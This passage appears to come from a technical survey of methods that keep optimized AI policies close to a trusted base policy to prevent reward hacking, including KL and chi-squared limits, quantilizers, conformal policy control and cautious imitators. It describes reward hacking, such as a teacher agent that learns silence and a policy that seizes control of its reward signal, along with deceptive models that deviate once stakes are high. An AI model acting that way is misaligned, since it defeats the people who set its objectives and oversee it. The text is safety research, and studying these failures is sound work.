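The limits above bound the probability of harm without assuming anything about the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues bound the true reward by assuming that the proxy is *r-correlated*, meaning that it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base.

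The proof is short. Rescale both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base. Call the rescaled true reward Z and the rescaled proxy Y. Let G be the new policy's average of Z and H its average of Y, which are its true and proxy gains over the base. With w now the ratio of occupancy measures,

H − rG = E[(w − 1)(Y − rZ)],

where E is an average under the base. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average of (w − 1)² is χ², and the average of (Y − rZ)² is 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r². So H − rG is at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives

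G ≥ (1/r) × (H − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

This matches the constant in Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem, which applies to any policy that only does things the base has some chance of doing. To use the theorem, a designer maximizes the proxy minus a penalty on √χ². The penalty's weight is the proxy's standard deviation under the base times √(1 − r²), so a proxy with a higher r needs a weaker penalty.

The bound guarantees an improvement only when the proxy gain H exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²). This is demanding because, by the same inequality, H can never exceed √χ². With r = 0.5, H must be more than 87% of the largest gain possible at that divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues show that in some tasks no policy meets this condition, even though some policy improves both rewards.

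The correlation is also hard to verify, because a sample from the base can miss a rare action with a large error. A developer could try to establish a correlation of at least 0.8 by showing that the reward model's average squared error is at most 20% of the true reward's variance. In the five-action example, suppose the true value is the score minus the harm. The correlation under the base is then about −0.95, because E's error is large enough to outweigh everything else despite its probability of 0.001. If the developer estimated the correlation from 500 actions drawn from the base, E would have a 61% chance of never appearing. The measured correlation would then be exactly 1, and the formula would set the penalty to zero. The ratio cap and the chi-squared bound on E don't depend on this estimate.

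### Experiments with occupancy limits

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on the traffic simulator, the insulin pump and three other tasks. In the pandemic task, a policy sets lockdown levels during a simulated pandemic, and the proxy leaves out political costs. In the tomato task, a robot waters plants, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the plants look watered. In the chatbot task, a small reward model is the proxy and a large one is the true reward. The table gives median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. Glucose scores are in thousands.

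| Method | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No limit | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Per-action KL | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Per-action chi-squared | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| Occupancy KL | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | same as per-action |
| Occupancy chi-squared | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | same as per-action |
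| Training on the true reward | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not tested |

Every penalty prevented the collapse. On the pandemic and glucose tasks, the per-action penalties did this by keeping performance at about the base's level, while the occupancy penalties improved on it. The occupancy penalties recovered more than 80% of the gap between the base and training on the true reward for glucose, but even the better one recovered only about a tenth of it for the pandemic.

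The evidence favors chi-squared over KL less strongly than it favors occupancy measures. The two occupancy penalties scored −1.15 and −1.25 on traffic, a small difference, and chi-squared scored 0.13 higher on the chatbot. When the penalty compared only the states visited, KL did slightly better on the pandemic. However, chi-squared worked across a wider range of penalty weights, which matters because all these scores, like the earlier traffic result, come from each method's best weight.

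### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use the same assumption differently. They consider every possible true reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. With G, H and χ² as before, the worst case is

G ≥ rH − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − H²).

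The formula splits the true reward into a part that follows the proxy and a part unrelated to it. The policy gains rH from the first part. An adversary chooses the second part to penalize whatever the policy does more often than the base. This penalty excludes the share of that change that the proxy gain already accounts for, so the formula subtracts H² from χ².

Liu and colleagues describe the earlier guarantee as weak, and their robust version gives a higher or equal bound for every policy. With r = 0.5 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of 0.50, up from 0.27 under the earlier bound, and a proxy gain of 0.6 limits the possible loss to 0.39, down from 0.53. But both bounds cross zero when the proxy gain H equals √((1 − r²)χ²), so they certify exactly the same policies as improvements. The robust bound is tighter on the size of the gain or loss, which can lead training to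 a different policy.

On the same five tasks, their method had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' and stayed competitive on the true reward. They trained with several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. This selection method avoids using the true reward, but it doesn't measure the real correlation, and the guarantee holds only if r matches that correlation.

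A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration in traffic. This rules out implausible worst cases, and a designer can see from the worst-case weights which features the policy could exploit. This version's advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features missing during training.

Liu and colleagues also found a practical flaw in the earlier method. Occupancy ratios can't be computed directly in large tasks, so both methods train a second network, a *discriminator*, to tell the new policy's behavior from the base's, and estimate the ratio from its output. Laidlaw and colleagues updated the discriminator only a few times per round, so their policies still visited some states that the base never reaches, where the true penalty should be infinite. More discriminator training greatly reduced these visits and improved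 worst-case returns. On the pandemic and glucose tasks, the discriminator detected no such visits for any policy, but Liu and colleagues can't rule out that it missed them. The discriminator has few examples of rare states to learn from, so its estimate is likely to be least reliable where the penalty matters most.

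## How tight the limit should be and what it costs

Every limit described so far needs a number, such as a cutoff probability, a fraction q or a penalty coefficient. Users usually care about keeping a risk low, for example having at most 2% of outputs be harmful, rather than about the number itself. Prinster and colleagues point out that developers usually find the number that meets a risk target by trial and error, and each trial means running a policy that may be unsafe.

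The safe policy's records can replace many of these trials. A new policy's expected loss equals the average, under the safe policy, of the density ratio times the loss. If the new policy takes a harmful action four times as often as the safe policy, each recorded instance of that action counts four times. The developer only needs to compute how likely each policy is to take an action, not predict how the world will react to it.

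If a developer estimates the risk of many candidates this way and picks the boldest one that looks safe, the choice favors candidates whose risk the records happen to understate. Picking the candidate with the highest score similarly favors those whose scores are too high by mistake.

### Conformal policy control

Prinster and colleagues' method, *conformal policy control*, builds the choice of candidate into the calculation. It needs a safe policy, an optimized policy, records of the safe policy's actions and losses, and a declared tolerance α. It then works as follows:

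1. For a bound β, clip each action's probability under the optimized policy to at most β times its probability under the safe policy. Divide the results by their total, ψ, so that they add up to 1.
2. Give each recorded action a weight w_i, its density ratio under the clipped policy.
3. Add one imaginary record with the largest possible weight, w_max, and the worst possible loss, B. The estimated risk is (Σ w_i × loss_i + w_max × B) / (Σ w_i + w_max).
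4. Start from the smallest β, which reproduces the safe policy, and raise it until the estimated risk exceeds α. Keep the last value that passed.
5. To act, draw an action from the optimized policy and accept it with probability min(1, β × safe probability / optimized probability). After a rejection, draw again.

Suppose the optimized policy in the five-action example picks E 90% of the time, D 5%, C 3%, and A and B 1% each. The loss is 1 for E and 0 for the rest. The developer has 1,000 records from the base distribution, and one of them is an E.

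| β | Probability of D | Probability of E (true risk) | Largest density ratio | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (the base) | 0.049 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.0025 | 2.5 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 10 | 1.98% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 91 | 16.7% |
| 900 (no clipping) | 0.05 | 0.90 | 900 | 94.7% |

With a tolerance of 2%, the search stops at β = 1, and the resulting policy is close to the 0.1-quantilizer. The largest density ratio is β/ψ, where ψ is the sum of the clipped probabilities, so it can be much higher than β. At β = 10, ψ is only 0.11, and dividing by it makes E 91 times as likely as under the base distribution.

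The imaginary record matters most when the real records contain no harm. The real records' weights add up to about n, the number of records, so with B = 1 the estimated risk is about w_max / (n + w_max). For a 2% tolerance, the density ratio can be at most about 2 with 100 harmless records and about 20 with 1,000. The correlation estimate in the previous section did not have this protection.

The search has to start from the safe end because risk doesn't always rise steadily as a limit loosens. Prinster and colleagues show this with a related task, removing doubtful claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions. A stricter confidence cutoff can increase the share of remaining claims that are false if it happens to remove true ones. Their search for a cutoff kept that share at or below every target they tried, from 0.5% to 10%. It also kept at least as many true claims as two older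 methods, and often many more.

Step 5 takes computing time. At β = 1 in the example, the sampler accepts one proposed action in ten. For a small β, it's faster to draw from the safe policy instead and reject some of those draws. At β = 0.1, that takes 2.5 draws per action, compared with 25 from the optimized policy.

### What the theorem promises

The guarantee is that

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

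where ε is the average relative change in the chosen β when one record is swapped for another. For a tolerance of 2% and B = 1, an ε of 1% gives a bound of about 3%, and an ε of 5% gives 6.9%. The calibration therefore has to be very stable for the theorem to promise anything close to the declared tolerance.

The theorem also assumes that the safe policy's true risk is already within the tolerance and that losses can't exceed B. Each policy must give some probability to every action the others might take. The distribution of situations the agent meets must stay the same, so a medical chatbot calibrated on routine questions loses the guarantee if it starts to receive emergencies.

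The proof uses exact weights, which take too long to compute once the records come from several successive policies. In practice, Prinster and colleagues treat the past policies as a single mixture and estimate the largest weight from a sample.

The guarantee is an average over situations and over possible sets of records. An overall risk of 2% could mean a 20% risk for one patient in ten and none for the others. An unlucky set of records can also produce a policy whose risk exceeds the tolerance. Prinster and colleagues consider an average suitable for deciding whether to deploy a system across a population, but less informative about a particular action in a particular case.

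### Designing sequences

The most demanding experiment imitated the design of biological molecules. A small language model generated sequences of 32 tokens, which scored points for containing certain patterns. A sequence was infeasible, like a protein that cells can't produce, if it contained any forbidden pair of neighboring tokens. The safe policy was trained on improvements found by an older search method. The optimized policy was then trained for 20 rounds with DPO, which Prinster and colleagues chose because it had produced many infeasible sequences in earlier work.

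Without control, the share of infeasible sequences soon passed 80%. Conformal policy control held it near the level the user declared. Moderate control, with a tolerance above 60%, produced slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the optimizer wasted fewer evaluations. A tolerance that high makes sense when a failure wastes one evaluation, but results at that level don't test whether the method can prevent rare and serious harm.

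Another experiment, on a two-dimensional problem with a declared tolerance of 40%, compared the method with a standard optimizer that learns its constraints as it runs. The standard optimizer exceeded the tolerance at all three sampling temperatures, while the method stayed below it and scored about as well or better.

### Requiring confidence before any change

The earlier *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) let users set a minimum performance and an acceptable probability δ of falling below it. Its algorithm uses a fifth of the records to find one candidate policy and saves the rest for a single test. The test reweights each recorded run's return by the run's density ratio and computes a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance. The algorithm returns the candidate if the bound is above the minimum and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

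Testing only one candidate keeps the error rate at its stated level. If each of two candidates has a 5% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one does could reach 10%.

When records are scarce, the search tends to find candidates that look excellent on the training share and then fail the test. To help candidates pass, Thomas and colleagues mix each one with the initial policy and choose the proportion by cross-validation, so the limit on distance comes from the data. In a half-and-half mixture, an action that the initial policy takes 40% of the time has a probability between 20% and 70%.

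The amount of data the method needs depends on the confidence bound. On Mountain Car, it found improvements with 900 recorded runs using a bound with no doubtful assumptions, or 400 with the mixing step. With a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the records, it needed as few as 50 runs, but the error rate can exceed δ. In the experiments, the error rate stayed below 0.6% when 5% was allowed. Thomas and colleagues also tried Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration on a 4×4 grid, but it needed more runs than their whole experiment covered to make a single change.

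The confidence level applies to one round of improvement, in which the chance of a mistake is at most δ. The original paper gave 2δ as the upper bound on the chance of any mistake over k rounds. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. At δ = 5%, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds.

Reweighting whole runs also makes the test reject even good policies if they differ much from the old one, because a few runs get huge weights and make the estimate uncertain. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) combines reweighting with a learned model of the environment, which steadies the estimate. On Mountain Car, this allowed much larger improvements than reweighting alone, and with 5,000 records it was at least as safe.

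Thomas and colleagues bound the chance of returning a bad policy, while Prinster and colleagues bound the average loss, which permits more departure from the safe policy but allows occasional violations. The older method, from Thomas and colleagues, can only accept or refuse a candidate policy. Prinster and colleagues' method, conformal policy control, can clip a policy that would fail that test until it's safe enough to use.

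### Rare successes and rare harms

Better calibration lets us set the loosest limit that the evidence supports, but that limit still restricts some useful behavior. If the base distribution produces a useful result with probability p, then under a ratio cap of c the new policy can produce it with probability at most cp. For the policy to produce that result half the time, the cap must be at least 1/(2p).

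If a trusted source finds a working design once in a million attempts, the cap must be at least 500,000 for the optimized system to find one half the time. The same cap also lets a one-in-a-million harm happen half the time, while a one-in-a-billion harm could happen at most 0.05% of the time. A cap therefore protects people well only when the harm is much rarer than the success.

The cap permits this harm but doesn't cause it. A score that ranks working designs above harmful ones will make the working designs more likely first. But if the score doesn't distinguish between them, a quantilizer raises the probability of both by the same factor, so a harm that was as rare as success in the base distribution becomes as common as success in the output.

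### Is quantilizing worth its cost?

Adam Jermyn turned this trade-off into a general objection in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. The base distribution could be a language model prompted to describe what a good person would do to accomplish a task. Drawing one answer gives roughly the abilities of a random good person, who is unlikely to take over the world but also unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. Drawing many answers and keeping the best gives more power, but does so by favoring answers less typical of the people the base was meant to represent.

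Jermyn sees two dangers in this. The model may imitate increasingly capable people, whose inventions can have worse side effects. It may also imitate something that isn't human, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. On this view, quantilizing is more dangerous to the extent that it makes the model more powerful.

Quantilizing also adds little power for the computing time. A quantilizer needs about 1/q samples to gain log₂(1/q) bits of selection, so a thousand samples give about 10 bits and a million give about 20. If the quality of answers is normally distributed, the best of a thousand averages 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million averages 4.9. Jermyn suspects that developers would do better to train a larger model for longer.

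One respondent argued that quantilizers are meant to be safer than *other* optimizers when the base really is safe and the task needs little filtering, and were never meant to make generative models safer. That seems right, and it narrows the claim a good deal. The respondent also considered the statistical trade-off less important than the risk that the training data aren't safe to begin with, and suggested that a student model trained on the filtered answers could avoid the computation that repeated sampling requires.

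Training a student saves samples, but repeating the process loosens the limit. If a student learns to reproduce the best tenth of a model's answers, and a second student learns the best tenth of the first one's, the second is a 0.01-quantilizer of the original model. After six rounds, an answer can be up to a million times as likely as it was under the original model, although no round needed more than about ten samples per answer.

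Another commenter similarly proposed that a model keep training on its own outputs while the prompt asks only for "pretty good" research, so that the standard gradually rises. Jermyn agreed that gradual improvement might avoid a sudden switch to imitating a deceptive AI, but thought a continuous path from an average human to a very dangerous model was plausible.

Prompts can use up the limit before any selection begins. The forum user RyanCarey notes in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that a model responding to a prompt acts like a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a human would have written that prompt. If one text in a million begins with a request to an extraordinarily capable scientist, conditioning on that opening makes texts that begin that way a million times as likely as in ordinary human writing.

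### The base model as a ceiling

Reinforcement learning moves the work of selecting outputs from use to training. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets language models produce answers that their base model couldn't. The debate mostly concerns *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which rewards answers that pass an automatic check. The main measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A high k is meant to show every problem a model can solve, even if it rarely does.

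*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. It reports that the base model could already sample the trained models' lines of reasoning, and that the range of solvable problems often narrowed as training went on. Six popular algorithms performed about equally well. *AGPO* (2026) agrees, reporting that training makes a single attempt more likely to succeed but that the model stops finding correct answers to some problems the base model could solve.

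Two papers from November 2026 report similar findings on narrower questions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* concludes that training changes the distribution of outputs but leaves the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, a model learned to derive solutions to one kind of string puzzle but went back to listing possibilities on unfamiliar kinds. Training on a second kind as well restored the better strategy, so the failure came at least partly from the choice of training problems.

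The strongest evidence against a ceiling comes from *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), which tracked the problems that the base model failed on all 256 attempts. An appreciable share of them became solvable during training. Overall pass@256 still fell because overtraining made other problems unsolvable, so a drop in pass@256 does not rule out real gains.

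Some of the apparent gains may be luck. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so it would have a 23% chance of solving it at least once in a second round of 256 without learning anything. Luck less easily explains another result in the same paper, where restricting the updates to the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can go beyond the base model's abilities if the problems are presented in a planned order.

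*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits much of the evidence on both sides. The chance of completing a long chain of reasoning is the product of the chances at each step. If a model gets each of 20 independent steps right 70% of the time, it completes the chain about once in 1,250 attempts. Practice on easier problems might raise the success rate at each step to 95%, and the model would then complete the chain 36% of the time. Increasing each step's success rate by a factor of less than 1.4 thus makes the complete solution about 450 times as likely. Whether that counts as a new ability or a sharper old one is partly a matter of definition.

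Theory suggests that the number of sampled answers and reward checks that training needs still depends on the base. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives a method for which the number of sampled answers needed grows slightly faster than linearly with a coverage coefficient. This coefficient is larger when the base rarely produces the answers that training should reach. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves a minimum number of reward checks for some tasks, an obstacle described in its subtitle as a "base model barrier".

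A better base reduces the capability lost to a tight limit. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, adds new patterns of reasoning, according to the 2025 paper that argued for a ceiling. If distillation raises the chance of success from one in a million to one in a hundred, a ratio of 50 is enough to succeed half the time. But the distilled model then becomes the base, so its developers need new evidence that it is safe.

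The outcome of this debate matters for safety as well as ability. If training only made common what the base model already did once in a few hundred attempts, a harm that the base produced once in a billion could stay rare. But the 20-step example applies equally to a harmful plan. If training can make one-in-a-million solutions routine, it could do the same for one-in-a-million harms, which a check of a few thousand outputs from the base would almost certainly have missed.

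## When the base is an imitation of a trusted policy

In most of these methods, the base is a model that predicts the behavior people trust, rather than the behavior itself. A language model predicts what people would write, and discrete BCQ learns what doctors would prescribe. Limiting distance from the model helps only if it also limits distance from the trusted behavior. Cohen and colleagues argue that a KL limit may fail to do this, even with a very good model.

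### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Their simplest example amounts to a coin flip. The trusted policy always shows tails, and the imitator shows heads with a small probability, say 0.5%. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the trusted policy, because it sometimes shows heads and the trusted policy never does.

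This imitator is good by the usual standard. Training minimizes the average of ln(trusted probability / imitator's probability) over actions drawn from the *trusted* policy, and here that average is −ln 0.995, or 0.005 nats. The average rises sharply if the imitator gives far too little probability to something the person does. It barely rises if the imitator gives a little probability to things the person never does, and an optimizer can exploit those.

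Suppose the base in the five-action example is such an imitator, the person never takes E, and the 0.001 probability on E reflects only the imitator's remaining uncertainty. By the training measure, the imitator is within about 0.001 nats of the person. Yet a KL budget of 1.9 nats lets an optimizer take E 37% of the time, and a ratio cap of 10 lets it take E 1% of the time. A high enough plausibility threshold would remove E, but only because the probability the imitator wrongly gives E is below the cutoff.

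Without an optimizer, the imitator would take E one time in a thousand. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction. The problem in this section comes from optimizing on top of the imitation.

### Why simple behavior stays possible

Better imitation may not be the answer, because the main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an imitator that is already close to ideal, a *Bayesian mixture*. It keeps a weighted list of candidate models of the person. After each recorded action, it multiplies every model's weight by the probability the model gave that action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Its prediction is the weighted average of the models' predictions.

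The starting weights favor simple models. The *description length* of something is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. A model whose program has n bits starts with a weight of 2^(−n). If the list contains every computable model, the method is Solomonoff induction, an ideal that no computer can carry out exactly.

The proof has five steps:

1. Choose an event that has never happened before and is easy to describe.
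2. For each model on the list, find its twin, which is also on the list. The twin makes the same predictions until the event happens. After that, it predicts that the person will follow a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
3. The twin's program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. These bits describe the event, the reward, a target level of reward and a search for a policy that reaches it. The twin therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight.
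4. Until the event happens, the twin and the original predict the same things, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
5. When the event happens, the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The mixture then gives every later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times its probability under the reward-maximizing policy.

The density ratio of that policy to the base is therefore at most 2^Δ, and its KL divergence from the base is at most Δ × ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per bit. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser limit of 1.44 nats per bit.) The argument doesn't depend on how the person would react to the event, because the imitator has no data on that reaction and so can't rule out a simple one.

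Δ may not be small in practice, because part of it is code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements, which could plausibly take hundreds of bits. At 300 bits, the switch uses at most 208 nats. But the agent uses them only once, however long it runs afterward. A limit that averages 0.001 nats per token allows 208 nats in a run of 208,000 tokens, and the agent can leave them all unused until the event happens by imitating the base.

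A ratio cap on whole runs would limit the switch much more tightly than a KL budget. If the base gave the switch a probability of 2^(−300), a KL budget of 20 nats would allow the policy to raise it to about 10%, while a ratio cap of 1,000 would keep it below 10^(−87).

The theorem concerns only reward. It becomes a safety problem if nearly maximal reward requires unsafe behavior, such as taking control of the reward signal and fixing it at its highest value. Cohen and colleagues consider this fairly plausible for a capable agent in the real world.

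### More data helps very slowly

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the next new one takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so it is eventually smaller than even the logarithm of the logarithm of elapsed time.

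The proof treats reaching a particular time step as an event. "Step number 10^100" is a short description of a very late moment, and however long the agent has run, some later step has a description nearly as short. The result is weaker than it sounds because that step may lie far beyond the lifetime of any real system. The paper's practical comparison with self-driving cars is more persuasive. Developers have enormous datasets, but their cars still meet unprecedented road conditions all the time.

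Ordinary training can favor simple behavior for another reason. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) considers a learner that can't tell several difficult actions apart. Suppose there are 20 difficult actions, each correct in a different situation, and the demonstrator takes the correct one 90% of the time and an easy action 10% of the time. The best-fitting learner of this kind gives each difficult action a probability of 4.5% and the easy one 10%, so the easy action becomes its most likely choice.

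### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument in the Mixtral experiment described earlier, in which an agent playing a teacher was rewarded for the student's positive replies and learned to say nothing. They first tried the usual penalty on each token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, but a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a policy network that could not exceed a total KL budget for each 256-token conversation, and gradually raised the budget from zero to 10 or 20 nats.

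With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing between turns, which left room for more replies and so more reward. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that change or for ensuring that every turn was empty. The agent still used almost all of it to move toward silence, with moderate success.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the agent with the larger budget won, with 95% margins of error. The base model counts as having a budget of zero.

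| Comparison | Judged "better" | Judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the base | 15.3 ± 4.1 | 29.0 ± 5.1 |
| 20 nats against the base | 11.3 ± 3.6 | 4.0 ± 2.2 |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7 ± 4.3 | 14.3 ± 4.0 |

More optimization made the teacher both worse and simpler, and, as noted earlier, longer conversations with the same budget didn't make silence any rarer.

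Cohen and colleagues suspect that the agents were further from real people than from Mixtral. A policy that always does something the base does once in 22,000 conversations has a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the base. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because the 10-nat agents were silent only some of the time. If they had followed this pattern in half of their conversations, 10 nats would be enough to allow it even if people did the same in only about one in two billion. Mixtral's predictions may also be accurate for its training data, since web text includes blank forms and broken transcripts, where one empty turn does predict another. The agent would then be exploiting an accurate model of a source that nobody should have trusted, and a better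 imitator wouldn't fix that problem.

The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can redirect a language model toward a simple pattern with little KL divergence. It doesn't test whether maximizing reward is simple, as the theorem requires. Silence was probably the best strategy here, but it's a simple behavior regardless of the reward. The experiment also had only three runs with 20 nats and four with 10, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the four because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

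### The lowest credible probability

The repair they propose replaces the imitator with a more cautious one, from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It works as follows:

1. Rank the candidate models of the demonstrator by their current weight.
2. Keep each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. These are the credible models.
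3. Give each action the lowest probability that any credible model gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. Use the remainder as the probability of asking the demonstrator to choose the action.

Suppose there are three credible models of the person in the five-action example.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
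| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.049 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| E | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for help | | | | 0.101 |

The minimum excludes E because two credible models assign zero probability to the person doing it, whereas a weighted average of the three models would keep E possible.

If the true model of the demonstrator is among the credible ones, a KL limit to this base is at least as strict as the same limit to the demonstrator. The base then gives every action at most its true probability, so ln(π/base) is at least ln(π/demonstrator) for every action, and therefore on average. Any policy within 10 nats of the base is thus within 10 nats of the demonstrator. The same argument applies to a ratio cap.

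Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true model stays credible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. Setting α to a hundredth of w makes this probability at least 99%. The proof assumes that the true model is on the list, which they admit is often unrealistic. Choosing α also requires an estimate of w.

The optimizer must also be allowed not to act. In the example, a policy that always chooses one of the five actions has a divergence of at least ln(1/0.899), or 0.11 nats, from the cautious base. If the credible models had no actions in common, the divergence would be infinite for every such policy. Cohen and colleagues would let the optimizer decline to choose, ideally with a human available to take over. They describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

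### How often it has to ask

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. Each recommendation sets four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The imitator considered 531,441 models of the agent's habits. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times, or in about 4% of the steps where a client needed a recommendation. No client quit, though each was programmed to do so if the recommendations clearly stopped matching its tastes.

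The general guarantee is far weaker. If the query probability at each step is θ, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|A| × α^(−3) × (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of actions. Since the sum is finite, queries must become rarer, though they may never stop. In the restaurant example, if all models start with equal weight, the limit is about 2 × 10^50.

The same constant weakens the guarantee about rare harms. An action can come from the imitator or from the demonstrator it asks, so its total probability can be up to 1 + θ times what it would be if the demonstrator always acted. These factors multiply over time. In the restaurant example, the theorem guarantees something only if a harmful event has a probability below e^(−10^16) under the demonstrator. The protection is much clearer for actions the demonstrator would *never* take, which have zero probability while the true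 model stays credible.

When Cohen announced the result in a forum post, michaelcohen (2021), *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the researcher Paul Christiano objected to the dependence on w. He worried about deceptive models, which predict the person correctly until an error would do serious harm. If a faithful model takes 100 bits more to specify than a deceptive one, it starts with 2^100 times less weight. A number of queries proportional to 2^100 would be unworkable.

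Cohen replied that a deceptive model has to work out both what the person would do and when to deviate, so the faithful model should be simpler. Christiano answered that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, since the shortest route to a behavior may be a program that writes another program. Vanessa Kosoy suggested asking the person only when no answer's models outweigh the rest by more than the deceptive models' total weight. Christiano agreed that this settles the number of queries for people who act deterministically, but said the number still depends on the ratio of the deceptive models' weight to the true model's, which he thought could well be 2^100 or more.

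### Partial versions

Cohen and colleagues proposed this imitator as a base when nobody knew how to run it at a useful scale, and the abstract of their 2025 conference version still calls it a theoretical alternative. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might stand in for the credible set, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe could happen, because the group could miss an important possibility.

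*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) develops a similar method from work on copyright protection. The method draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average over all the models. After R rejections, it gives no answer. The probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the s safest models' average probability of producing one, even if nobody knows which models those are.

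With s = 1 and R = 1, the method returns each output with exactly the lowest probability that any model gives it, and it declines to answer instead of asking for help. For the three models in the table, it would decline 10.1% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling with three sources of images, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random returns an image with a hidden number a third of the time. With s = 2, consensus sampling returned none in 30 attempts, and the refusal rate fell from 37% at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. But the two safe sources were the same model with the same prompt, so their output distributions were identical.

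Separately trained language models may agree very little on long texts, which Kalai and colleagues call a crucial limitation. If disagreement among credible models gave a cautious imitator a 1% chance of asking for help at each token, it would finish a 1,000-token answer without help about once in 23,000 attempts. Models can agree more on short or tightly specified answers.

Two other methods avoid refusals but give up some of the protection. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) requires that a group of models can always eventually answer, even if the answer may be risky. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to sample approximately from combinations of models, including the minimum, but rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. In the five-action example, this would multiply each minimum by 1.11. If the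 minimums added up to only a thousandth, it would multiply them by 1,000, and the base could again give an action far more probability than the demonstrator does.

Caution can also be built into the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to give low estimates and then optimized policies against it. A KL penalty made policies much better when the reward model was an ordinary one, but policies optimized against the pessimistic model did better without the penalty. This approach doesn't need a perfect imitator, but the reward model's estimates have to stay low for any outputs the optimization produces.

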